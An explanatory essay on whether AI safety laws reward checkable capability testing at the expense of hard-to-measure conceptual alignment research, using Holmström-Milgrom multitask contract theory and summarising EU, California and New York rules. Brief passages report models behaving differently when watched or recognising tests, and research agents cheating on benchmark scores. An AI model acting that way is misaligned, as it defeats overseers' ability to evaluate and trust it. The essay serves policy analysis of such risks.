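# The multitask incentive problem: do AI safety mandates crowd out alignment work that cannot be measured?

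## What safety rules can see and what alignment research they cannot

The multitask incentive problem comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to do what it wants. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties and bases pay on those, the worker tends to neglect the rest. The same thing may happen when governments regulate AI safety, because officials can check some kinds of safety work far more easily than others.

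Suppose an AI company has 100 safety researchers. Sixty test whether the newest model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus or break into a corporate network, and every test ends in a report. The other forty, the theorists, study whether such tests could ever show a highly capable model to be safe, given that it might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. After a year the theorists may have a few memos, an argument that a popular method fails, and an unresolved disagreement. A new law then requires the company to run and document tests before each release or pay a fine. The company moves fifteen theorists to testing. It still employs 100 safety researchers and its reports get longer, so nobody outside the company can tell that it is doing less theoretical work.

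The company is invented, and a real one might react differently, for instance by hiring fifteen new testers. It is an open question whether such laws draw people and attention away from work that officials cannot check. The answer depends on what makes the theorists' work so hard to observe.

### The regulator, the company and moral hazard

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A mandate here is a legal duty on AI developers to carry out and document specified safety work. The European Union and other jurisdictions now impose such duties.

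Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. A client, for example, is the principal of a lawyer. Under a mandate, the regulator is the principal, and the AI company with its staff is the agent. Inside the company, managers are the principals and research teams are the agents. In the standard setting, which Holmström (2016) describes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, both sides know the same things when they make their agreement. The agent then chooses how much effort to make, but the principal sees only the result, which depends on both effort and luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally. For an AI company, it covers how many people a project gets, how good they are and how much computing power they may use.

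Moral hazard is harder to manage when an agent has several duties, because incentives also affect how the agent divides attention among them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows this with a formal model. In his lecture, Holmström gives the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a likely example. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to measure. It is much harder to monitor whether crews follow every safety rule, and a short delay in repairing a backup system looks harmless on the day. At BP, safety as a whole was hard to measure. An AI mandate makes part of safety measurable, and the worry is that incentives will then draw attention away from the rest.

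A principal may struggle to enforce good work because effort is hidden, but the problem can remain even when informed people can see how good the work is. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Both sides know that high-ash coal costs the plant more to burn, but the mine may still be within its rights to deliver it.

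Work is observable if informed people can judge it, and verifiable if they can also prove their judgement to a court or a regulator. Ash is a mild case, since a laboratory can measure it once somebody thinks to name it. For much of the theorists' work, no test exists even after somebody has named it. Their head of department may know that one memo saved the company from a bad plan but be unable to prove it to an official.

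Rule makers therefore tend to regulate what they can verify. In *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a meeting of some 200 researchers and officials, Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea's AI safety institute points out that many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Kim says this is because computing power is easy to measure, although it tracks risk poorly.

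### Why some research resists measurement

Everyone can agree before a test starts that it will produce a score on a stated set of tasks and a description of the method. Research into what would count as evidence of safety has no comparable agreed output. It may produce a distinction, an objection or a better question, and two competent supervisors can disagree about how much of that a good year should yield. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, call such work fuzzy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, contrast it with crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people who struggle to define a bus can still recognise one in a photograph. The difficulty arises when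 human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues hold that alignment research contains many such tasks.

Alignment work may also take years to show its value. In 2018 several groups proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems more able than themselves. One was debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a human judge. At first the case for these proposals was mostly theoretical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, observes that researchers have become better able to test such ideas as models have improved. A manager reviewing the proposals in 2019, or a regulator working to an annual reporting cycle, could not have waited for that. It may never be acceptable to test the most important outcome directly, because nobody can safely release a very capable model into situations where it could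 do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results.

Negative results are especially hard to measure. Suppose a theorist spends eight months on a proposed safety method and finds a flaw that nobody can repair. The company now knows not to rely on the method, and other teams can drop it. But a progress report would show no new method and no improved score, much as if the theorist had done nothing. Physics honours some negative results. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the aether, the medium that physicists supposed carried light, and found none. Bowkis and colleagues count that experiment, along with Einstein's theory of 1905, among the work that forced physicists to abandon the aether. But other physicists could check the result by rebuilding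 the apparatus, while a theorist who finds a hole in a safety argument can offer only another argument as evidence.

Few people are qualified to judge that other argument. A group founding a peer-reviewed journal for the field explains in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that reviewing is in short supply because reviewers get little for it. Much alignment research appears as preprints, company reports and forum posts. The journal's policy statement calls the informal review of such work "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert scrutiny only for the most popular pieces. The journal plans to favour conceptual and theoretical papers at its launch, but one of its organisers, the physicist Jess Riedel, has hesitated over philosophical submissions, asking whether reviewers could improve them and fearing that "even a slight perception of softness" might hurt a young journal. Governments are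 even further from the work. At the Seoul workshop, Cozmin Ududec of the UK institute said that without deep technical expertise in government and among independent evaluators, officials cannot even tell what is solid and what is missing in a published safety report.

### Five kinds of safety work

These obstacles affect some kinds of a safety team's work more than others. The five examples below are ordered from the easiest for an outsider to check to the hardest.

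| Kind of work | What the outsider receives | What the outsider can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | A score and a report | Whether the company ran the test and, by repeating it, whether the score is right | Whether the test resembles real use |
| Reducing a known failure, such as flattery of users | Scores before and after | The size of the change, including on tests the developer never saw | Whether the better behaviour will last in new settings |
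| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Findings about what parts of the model do | Whether altering those parts has the predicted effect | What the findings imply about safety |
| Safety case, the overall argument that a model is safe enough | A document | Whether the document exists and cites real results | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Foundations of agency: what it is for a system to have goals | Definitions, arguments, sometimes theorems | Whether the proofs are valid | Whether the definitions capture anything that matters |

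Even a dangerous-capability test is less precise than its score suggests. Noam Brown of OpenAI told the Seoul workshop that GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on a test of hacking skill against 79% for its predecessor, although the improvement in use was large. The scores were close because the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered. A regulator who verified both scores could still have wrongly concluded that the new model was only slightly better.

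Tests of alignment are even weaker than tests of ability. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes the company's own measurements of alignment as focused on "relatively surface-level properties", adequate for current chatbots but insufficient for later systems. One reason is that models may behave differently when they think they are being watched. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported in Seoul that models complied more often with instructions that conflicted with their values when they were told that someone was more likely to be watching. This is close to the theorists' worry about models that recognise a test.

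Interpretability research is partly measurable because experiments can settle some of its questions. A researcher may find a pattern inside a model and label it "deception", but the label is not evidence, as Atticus Geiger of the company Goodfire stressed at the same workshop. The researcher still has to show that the pattern has an effect.

The safety case matters most for regulation because an official can confirm that a company has filed one but still cannot judge its quality. Judging it means combining evidence whose errors may be linked. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some reason to think a model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. If they all rest on the same unproved theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong together. The combined evidence can mislead even if no single paper contains a mistake.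 A company can therefore meet a mandate for a safety case without doing the thinking that would make the document useful.

### Experiment, proof and argument

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how disputes about it can be settled. His essay's larger subject is whether AI systems could take over this research, and he expects that to go better where people can tell good work from bad.

Experiments settle many questions. In the simplest cases, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a task. Most of what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research is less tidy and resembles ordinary science. Researchers argue about whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but rival interpretations usually lead to different predictions, which researchers can test. Mathematics and formal logic provide a separate check, since people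 are fairly good at establishing whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith credits these two checks with much of the success of the sciences and observes that fields struggle without them, as economists do when they cannot run controlled experiments.

The remaining category is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, with no later result to show who was right. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debate, all fields with long-running disagreements. In alignment, it includes working out how a system might go wrong, clarifying what agency is, criticising approaches that nobody can yet test, and building overall strategies and safety cases.

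Conceptual work can become empirical. Supervision by debate, for example, began as a conceptual proposal and later became a subject of experiments. So Carlsmith calls work conceptual when no test is available by the time people need to judge it. A theorem about "goals" or "honesty" depends on a definition, and no proof can establish that the definition captures what people care about, so he counts that part of formal work as conceptual too.

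How much harm the theorists' absence would do depends on how much conceptual research is needed. Carlsmith reports that some colleagues consider it nearly the only research that matters, while others consider it nearly irrelevant. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that an AI able to do alignment research as well as the best humans can be built without major untestable conceptual advances. If he is right, a mandate that displaced some of this work in the next few years would do less damage than the most worried researchers fear. Even then, he thinks conceptual research would be useful for setting strategy and choosing among experiments.

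### Is alignment research easy to judge after all?

Some researchers reject the premise that alignment work is hard to judge. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating alignment work is "a lot easier" than producing it, and in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he makes the same claim about academic research generally. A paper that took months to write may take an expert a few hours to assess. Others go further and hold that alignment research is unusually easy to check, easier than a builder's or a programmer's work. They have a point, because readers can inspect a written argument directly, while a builder can hide bad wiring behind plaster.

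The best recent evidence on this side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and received scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For every failure, the best-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not call the comparison fair, because the humans had one attempt and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150.

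In the dispute about judging research, the scoring matters more than the race because an automatic process ranked the methods well enough to guide a search, without a human expert reading each one. Leike's side is right about work of this type. The scoring did need protection, because when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

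But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Their result shows that progress on the benchmarked failures is easy to judge, but it doesn't make progress on the other problems any easier to judge. It may also widen the gap between the two, because measurable work is getting cheaper first. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

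Researchers have a poor record of judging conceptual alignment work. Carlsmith quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the alignment problem, that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, without being able to tell who was right. Both had published their reasoning at great length, yet informed readers still could not agree. Bowkis and colleagues add that other sciences survive bad judgement because later experiments expose it, while in alignment the release of a dangerous model might be what exposes it.

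Leike's claim can survive all of this because it only compares judging research with producing it. Judging may be much easier and still be too hard to support a fine or a licence. For that, a regulator needs a standard that it can state beforehand and defend when the company objects. Much empirical alignment research could be judged by such a standard, but most conceptual research could not, even when specialists agree that it is good. Some conceptual research also deals with what the writer Wei Dai calls illegible problems, whose importance company leaders and policymakers do not readily grasp.

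### The company as the agent

Writers on AI safety have used principal-agent theory for years, mostly with the AI as the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal that designers write into a system to an incomplete contract, because it leaves out much of what the designers want. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats it as established. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether financial rewards and penalties would work on an AI system as they do on a person. A company is a far more conventional agent, since it has a budget and lawyers and tries to avoid fines.

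A smaller literature does put the regulated firm in that role. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) describes two layers, with regulators supervising banks while both try to control their own AI systems. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a problem of unequal information between the authority and the company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) comes closest to the displacement worry. It presents a mathematical model in which one firm builds a general system and others adapt it for particular uses. A weak minimum standard that binds only the adapting firms can leave the final products less safe than having no standard. But the model treats safety as a single level, on which the regulator can set a threshold and punish any shortfall, so the firms have no second kind of safety work to neglect.

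## The Holmström-Milgrom model of two tasks with one measured

When Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, people in education were arguing over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. There was already some reason to worry about the tests, because in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given her geography classes the answers to a statewide exam to raise her own performance rating.

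Standard economic models favoured the supporters of paying teachers for results, because they treated teaching as a single task, and paying for results produces more of it. Holmström and Milgrom gave the teacher two tasks, let the school measure only one, and asked how strongly the school should reward that one. The best reward can be strong or zero, depending on a few quantities, and the derivation needs only basic algebra. The same algebra applies to an AI company whose researchers can either run tests that a regulator can check or do conceptual alignment research that it cannot check.

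### What the teacher and the school each want

Let t1 be the teacher's effort on basic skills and t2 her effort on higher-order thinking. The school sees only a test score, x:

x = t1 + noise

The noise is luck, such as an unusually able class or a badly worded exam. It averages out to zero, and its variance, written σ², is larger when luck matters more. The score does not depend on t2 at all, so higher-order teaching is unmeasured work in the strictest sense. The school pays

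pay = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the incentive strength, the amount by which pay rises for each extra point.

Effort has a private cost to the teacher, C(t1, t2), which the model expresses in money. The cost can be negative, since people enjoy some of their work. A positive α also makes pay uncertain, because luck affects the score. A teacher who dislikes uncertainty values her pay at less than its average, and the difference is the risk premium:

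risk premium = ½rα²σ²

Here r measures how much the teacher dislikes risk. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average pay, r is zero, and so is the premium. Doubling α quadruples the premium. The formula is this simple because Holmström and Milgrom assume that the noise follows a bell curve and that the teacher's attitude to risk does not change with her wealth.

The job is therefore worth αt1 + β − C − ½rα²σ² to the teacher. If B(t1, t2) is the value of the teaching to the school, the school is left with B − αt1 − β after paying her. When one adds the two together, the pay cancels out:

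joint surplus = B − C − ½rα²σ²

The best α maximizes this surplus. The school can then set β just high enough for the teacher to take the job. It needs to judge how much each kind of teaching matters, but it does not have to measure B. A regulator would likewise need to judge how much conceptual research matters, and specialists disagree widely about that.

The teacher decides how to divide her effort. She keeps adding effort to a task until the next small unit costs her as much as it earns. A unit of t1 earns α and a unit of t2 earns nothing, so she stops where

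C1 = α and C2 = 0

C1 is the cost to her of one more unit of t1, and C2 is the cost of one more unit of t2. With no reward for higher-order teaching, she does it only as long as she enjoys it.

### A worked example

Suppose the teacher's private cost is

C = ½(t1² + t2²) + ½t1t2 − t1 − t2

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more she does of it. The term ½t1t2 makes the tasks substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes further effort on the other more tiring. The last two terms represent her own liking for the work, which is why she does some of both without any reward.

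For this cost, C1 = t1 + ½t2 − 1 and C2 = t2 + ½t1 − 1. Setting C1 equal to α and C2 equal to zero gives two equations in two unknowns. The second gives t2 = 1 − ½t1, and putting that into the first yields

t1 = (2 + 4α)/3 and t2 = (2 − 2α)/3

The table compares three contracts for the teacher. It leaves out luck for now, and each unit of t1 is worth 1 to the school. The last two columns give the joint surplus when a unit of t2 is worth 1 and when it is worth 2.

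| Incentive strength α | t1 (measured) | t2 (unmeasured) | Total effort | Private cost | Surplus, t2 worth 1 | Surplus, t2 worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | −0.50 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

From the first row to the last, the score triples and the teacher's total effort rises by half. An inspector would be pleased by either change, but neither shows whether the pupils are better off.

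If the two tasks are equally valuable, the surplus is 2 + ⅔(α − α²), which is largest when the incentive strength α is 0.5. At that strength the teacher does half as much higher-order teaching as she did on a fixed salary, but the contract is still the best one available. Crowding out therefore does not by itself show that a reward is a mistake. Anyone who objects to an AI mandate because it displaces conceptual research also has to argue that the lost research was worth more than the extra testing.

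Even the best reward for scores raises the surplus only from 2.00, under a fixed salary, to 2.17. If the school could also measure and reward t2, it would set both rewards at 1, the teacher would put 1.33 into each task, and the surplus would be 2.67. The best reward for scores therefore closes only a quarter of the gap between paying a fixed salary and rewarding both tasks.

If higher-order teaching is worth twice as much as basic skills, the benefit to the school is t1 + 2t2, which equals 2 at every incentive strength in the table. As α rises, the teacher adds two units of t1 for each unit of t2 she gives up, so she works harder but the school gains nothing. Her private cost still rises, so the best α is now zero.

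If higher-order teaching is worth three times as much, the best α is −0.5. The school would dock the teacher's pay for good scores, and she would spend all her effort teaching higher-order thinking. This would not work in a real school, because she could tell her pupils to leave answers blank and collect the money without changing her teaching. As *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* notes, when an agent can lower the measured result without effort, the best the principal can do is offer no incentive at all. This can be true even when the measured task is valuable and the measure is perfectly accurate.

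### The general formula

The example relied on one particular cost function. To get the general result, we can suppose that the school raises α just enough to obtain one more small unit of t1, and add up the gains and losses. B1 and B2 are the value to the school of one more unit of each task. C11 and C22 are how fast the cost of a further unit of each task rises as the teacher does more of it. C12 is how much one more unit of one task adds to the cost of a further unit of the other.

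The school gains B1 from the extra unit of t1, but that unit also makes higher-order teaching, t2, more tiring by C12. Each unit of t2 that the teacher drops makes it less tiring by C22, so she drops C12/C22 units, and the school loses B2 times that amount.

The extra unit of t1 costs the teacher α, because she was already working up to the point where the next unit cost exactly that. The cut in t2 makes no difference to her, because its marginal cost was zero. She also bears more risk. To get the extra unit, the school had to raise α by C11 − C12²/C22, where C11 is the rise in the marginal cost of t1 and C12²/C22 is the amount by which doing less t2 offsets that rise. Each unit of α adds rσ²α to the risk premium.

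At the best α, the net gain to the school equals the extra cost to the teacher:

B1 − B2·C12/C22 = α + rσ²α(C11 − C12²/C22)

Solving for α gives the formula in the 1991 paper:

**α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))**

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. That displaced value is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up (C12/C22) times the value of each unit (B2). The denominator is 1 plus an allowance for risk, which is larger when the agent is more averse to risk, when the measure is noisier, or when the agent's effort responds less to α.

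In the example, C11 and C22 are both 1 and C12 is ½. If the tasks are equally valuable, the numerator is 1 − ½ = ½ and the denominator is 1 + ¾rσ². Without noise, the best α is 0.5, as before. If rσ² is 4/3, the denominator is 2, so the best α falls to 0.25 and the teacher chooses t1 = 1 and t2 = 0.5. If the school kept α at 0.5, the risk premium would be 0.17, which would cancel the gain over a fixed salary.

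The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator determines whether the school should reward the measured task at all. More accurate tests reduce σ², which raises the optimal reward when the numerator is positive, but they cannot justify a reward when it is zero or negative. When the tasks are substitutes, better measurement of the first task leads the school to choose a contract that produces less of the second. For the same reason, an AI regulator that improves its capability tests, and sensibly gives them more weight, could end up with less conceptual research. The gain in measured work may well be worth that loss.

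The formula also covers complements, for which C12 is negative. The second term then adds to the first, because rewarding measured work also increases unmeasured work. If the ½ in the example were −½, the best noise-free α would be 1.5, higher than the value of the measured task alone.

Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, points out that once the effort levels are known, interactions between tasks affect the best incentive only through the agent's own costs, not through the tasks' value to the principal. Good theory may make test reports more useful to the public, but that does not change the best incentive at given effort levels. The question for a mandate is whether documenting tests raises or lowers the company's cost of conceptual research.

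So far the second task has been either perfectly measured or completely unmeasured, but most work is somewhere in between. In the general version of the model, the school can also reward a poor measure of t2. Assume the same costs as in the example, equally valuable tasks, and a perfect measure of t1. If the measure of t2 is also perfect, the best reward for each task is 1. If luck and the teacher's dislike of risk make rσ² equal to 1 for the measure of t2, the best reward falls to 0.5 for t2 and to 0.75 for t1. As the measure of t2 gets worse without limit, the best reward approaches 0 for t2 and 0.5 for t1, even though t1 and its measure have not changed.

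Holmström explains in his lecture that when the reward for the easily measured task equals its full value, the last unit of effort on it is barely worth making. Reducing the reward slightly therefore loses almost no value on that task and frees attention for the other one.

### One pool of attention

The teacher in the example likes some variety, so she gives up higher-order teaching gradually. Holmström and Milgrom devote most of their paper to a starker case, in which an hour of attention is equally tiring on either task, so how tiring the work is depends only on the total, t1 + t2. The agent is content to work up to some total, L, and needs extra pay to go beyond it.

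*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* gives the example of a builder who remodels a home. The owner can verify whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot prove much about courtesy, attention to detail or the quality of the advice. Delays are common and disruptive, and a punctuality bonus would be easy to write, yet home remodelling contracts seldom include one, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality and can reward speed without losing care.

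Now suppose that a job done without care is worth nothing, however punctual it is, so B(t1, 0) = 0, where t1 is still the measured task. (The paper numbers the builder's tasks the other way round.) Its Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract is then a fixed fee (α = 0), even if the builder is risk-neutral.

- **α is zero.** The builder works L hours and does not mind how they are divided. The owner asks for the most valuable split, which includes some care. The surplus is the value of that split, a positive number, minus C(L). There is no risk premium.
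- **α is positive.** Moving an hour from care to speed costs the builder nothing and earns α. The builder therefore moves every hour, t2 falls to zero and the job is worth nothing. What remains is the builder's cost and perhaps a risk premium. Since L is the total at which the cost is lowest, the surplus is at most −C(L), which is less than under the fixed fee.
- **α is negative.** The builder avoids measured work and spends L hours on care alone. With a fixed fee, the owner could have had this split merely by asking for it, with no risk premium, so the negative reward can never do better.

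The size of the bonus hardly matters in this proof, since even a cent an hour diverts all the builder's attention from care. The proof doesn't depend on luck or risk aversion, so the result holds for a risk-neutral agent. The paper's later propositions, on ownership, outside work and job design, use the same model of attention.

The invented AI company with 100 safety researchers resembles the builder in that, if it will not hire, anyone who moves to testing leaves theoretical work. Proposition 1 depends on theory being essential, which is much less clear. Suppose instead that the values of the two tasks simply add up. Let the agent be content to do a total of 1 unit of work, with a cost of ½(total − 1)², and let a unit of measured work be worth 1. A reward of 1 per measured unit produces 2 units of measured work and a surplus of 1.5. A fixed fee produces 1 unit of whatever the principal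 asks for. If unmeasured work is also worth 1 per unit, the fixed fee yields a surplus of only 1, so the reward is better even though it eliminates unmeasured work. The fixed fee is better only if unmeasured work is worth more than 1.5 per unit. People who consider conceptual research nearly irrelevant to safety could therefore accept the whole proof and still favour a strong reward for testing.

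There is a second condition that I would expect to fail more often in practice.

A builder paid a fixed fee has no preference between speed and care, and so does what the owner asks. An AI company is rarely this indifferent, because customers and investors reward it for products regardless of what the regulator does. Removing a reward for testing would not by itself move staff back to theory, since the company might assign them to product work instead.

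### Distortion without risk

Proposition 1 suggests that the multitask problem does not depend on risk aversion, so it could still apply to an AI company with billions in revenue, which may care little about the luck in a single test result. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reaches the same conclusion by a different route. He shows that contracts that tie pay to something other than what the principal wants generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the agent is risk-neutral. How well these contracts perform depends on how the measure relates to the principal's objective.

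Holmström offers a simple version. The agent has a useful activity, e1, and a useless one, e2, which amounts to manipulating the measure. The principal values only e1, but sees only the sum:

x = e1 + e2

Suppose that there is no luck and that the agent's cost is ½(e1² + e2²). The agent then sets both activities equal to α. The principal gets a benefit of α and the agent bears a cost of α², so the surplus is α − α², which peaks at 0.25 when α is 0.5. At full strength, with α equal to 1, the surplus is zero because the cost of the manipulation cancels the net gain from the useful work. A principal who could see e1 separately would get a surplus of 0.5.

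Holmström's example of such manipulation is Wells Fargo. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, measured their performance daily and kept raising the targets. Some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. By one estimate, the accounts brought in about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation.

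In Baker's model, the agent learns something about the circumstances that the principal doesn't know, and then chooses how hard to work. The agent works hardest when effort most improves the measure, which may not be when effort most benefits the principal. A developer has the same kind of information advantage over a regulator if it knows which of its models will do well on a required test and which are worrying.

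Baker's distortion and the neglect of t2 can occur together. A company might do less conceptual research and also spend time padding its reports. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* notes that, with a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives are exactly the same as in the model with luck and risk aversion. A regulator therefore cannot dismiss the problem by arguing that large companies can bear risk.

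### What the results assume

Pay in this model is linear, so each extra point earns the same amount. Real contracts often use thresholds instead, and a mandate usually sets a floor. Holmström and Milgrom defended linear pay in a 1987 paper, partly because it is hard to game. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target may hold back sales once the target is met, or once it is out of reach, to get a head start on the next month. If every sale earns the same commission, the salesperson has no reason to hold back.

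Later theory supports linear contracts on other grounds. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. If a principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and judges each contract by the worst outcome it might allow, no contract gives a better guarantee than a linear one. This seems to fit a regulator who cannot foresee how companies will respond to a rule, although a regulator need not judge rules by their worst outcome.

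*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) examines linear pay for an agent who receives a reward for each of several tasks but no fixed payment. If doubling every effort quadruples the cost, the agent's pay comes to twice the cost of the work. A principal who could pay for the effort directly would pay only the cost. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the principal can take back the excess because the fixed payment β can be negative.

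In the simple model, the agent chooses only once how to divide effort. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that the same linear contract is also best when the agent works continuously and watches the results come in, provided that conditions stay the same. They consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. The value of conceptual research can take much longer to become clear, so the model probably describes a company's yearly staffing decisions better than an entire research programme.

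The assumption that people do some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it matters even more, because otherwise there would be nothing to crowd out. If the teacher did not like the work, her cost would be only ½(t1² + t2²) + ½t1t2, and on a fixed salary she would do nothing. With a reward, she would put α into basic skills and still no effort into higher-order teaching. Without noise, the best incentive would then be 1, the full value of the measured task, however much the school valued the other one. Stole states explicitly that the first bit of unmeasured work must have a negative cost to the agent. For an AI company, the worry about mandates therefore applies only if researchers or managers would otherwise do conceptual work out of curiosity, conviction or concern for the company's future.

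Finally, the model has one principal. Stole describes an extension by Avinash Dixit in which several principals offer contracts to the same agent without coordinating. If each can reward or penalise every result, each tries to draw the agent away from the others' tasks. This weakens the combined incentive, as if the agent's risk were multiplied by the number of principals. If there is one task worth 1 in total, and noise and risk aversion would lead a single principal to set α at 0.5, three principals together end up at 0.25.

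If each principal can reward only the result it cares about, incentives are stronger than in the unrestricted case, because the principals have to compete for the agent's attention. An AI company answers to investors who reward revenue, customers who reward useful products, and regulators. If a regulator increases its reward for documented tests, the company may move staff to testing from product work as well as from theory. The model with one principal and two tasks cannot show how many would come from each.

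## How AI safety laws reward documented work

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the school pays the teacher for every extra point on the test. The laws of the European Union, California and New York instead require AI developers to produce certain records and set penalties for failing to do so. The threat of a penalty can motivate a company much as a bonus does, but only until the company has complied. The model therefore fits these laws imperfectly.

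### What the laws require in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall on large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework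 covers ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, and handles models that circumvent oversight inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending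 on severity.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics, and allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. The largest fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's new office to run the scheme made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler (2026)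 reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document attempts to make the models misbehave, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant to only a small number of companies. Signatories commit to a safety and security framework and, according to the law firm Kennedys, to a full process of risk assessment and mitigation before a model goes on the market. They also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, to bringing in independent evaluators.

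The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would not reproach signatories of the Code of Practice who were still working towards full compliance. That leniency ended on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

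| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Framework | Yes, under the code | Public, with yearly review | Public and "in detail", with yearly review |
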